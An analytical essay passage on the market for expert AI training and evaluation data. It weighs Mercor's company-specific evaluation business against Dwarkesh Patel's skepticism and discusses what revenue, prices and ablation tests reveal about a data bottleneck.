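In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) argues that professional work requires knowing both how people generally do a task and how a particular company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards. No public benchmark can contain this company-specific knowledge, so Mercor builds an evaluation set from a customer's actual workflows, tests models on it, and trains an open model where the results are poor. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*, reports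 that Mercor raised the $750 million largely to expand this business. An investor told Riley that laboratories had been the main buyers so far, but this would change as open models became good enough to build on.

Dwarkesh Patel agrees that jobs depend heavily on local knowledge, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn this. Patel argues that nobody would find it worthwhile to build a training process for how one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task.

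Whether Patel or Mercor is right depends on how many people do the same work. Suppose a custom evaluation set has 200 tasks at $1,000 each and leads to a model that saves each worker an hour a week, worth $50. An insurer with 500 claims handlers would save $1.2 million over a 48-week year and recover the $200,000 in two months. A research group with one technician would save $2,400 a year and take 83 years to recover it. Company-specific evaluation could therefore become a large business without covering the small, varied duties Patel has in mind. Mercor's forecast also assumes that companies will pay an outsider for this evaluation, although their own employees know the local rules best.

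### What rising revenue can prove

Mercor's growth shows that laboratories expect expert data to be worth its price, and that neither synthetic data nor their own staff have replaced outside suppliers. It doesn't show that data is a bottleneck, which would mean that another dollar spent on data would improve models more than another dollar spent on compute. Laboratories have been raising their spending on both.

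Companies would buy some expert data even if it did little good. Huxiu's purchasing manager described companies spending a budget because it already existed, and some Chinese suppliers reportedly promise shares to people who can influence orders. A laboratory may also buy whatever its competitors buy, for fear of missing something. Such spending can disappear quickly. Palazzolo points out in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that customers have occasionally cut back, and concludes that data suppliers are important but "not absolutely crucial".

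Prices would be better evidence than revenue of a shortage of good tasks. If laboratories badly wanted more of them and nobody could produce more, the price of a given task should rise while the number sold stayed fairly flat. Mercor's revenue has instead grown several times over with only a modest increase in its margin, which suggests that the supply of what it sells can expand. The best tasks could still be scarce, since total revenue combines them with everything else and no one has published prices over time for tasks of constant quality.

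The most informative evidence is private. Buyers in China have begun to test each supplier's data with ablation experiments, in which they train a model with and without the data and compare the results. Huxiu reports that they permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't help. These tests can be crude, and the same data sometimes helps one laboratory's model but not another's. Still, a laboratory that runs one has one of the two measurements needed to test the bottleneck claim. The other is what the same money would achieve if the laboratory spent it on more attempts at its existing tasks.
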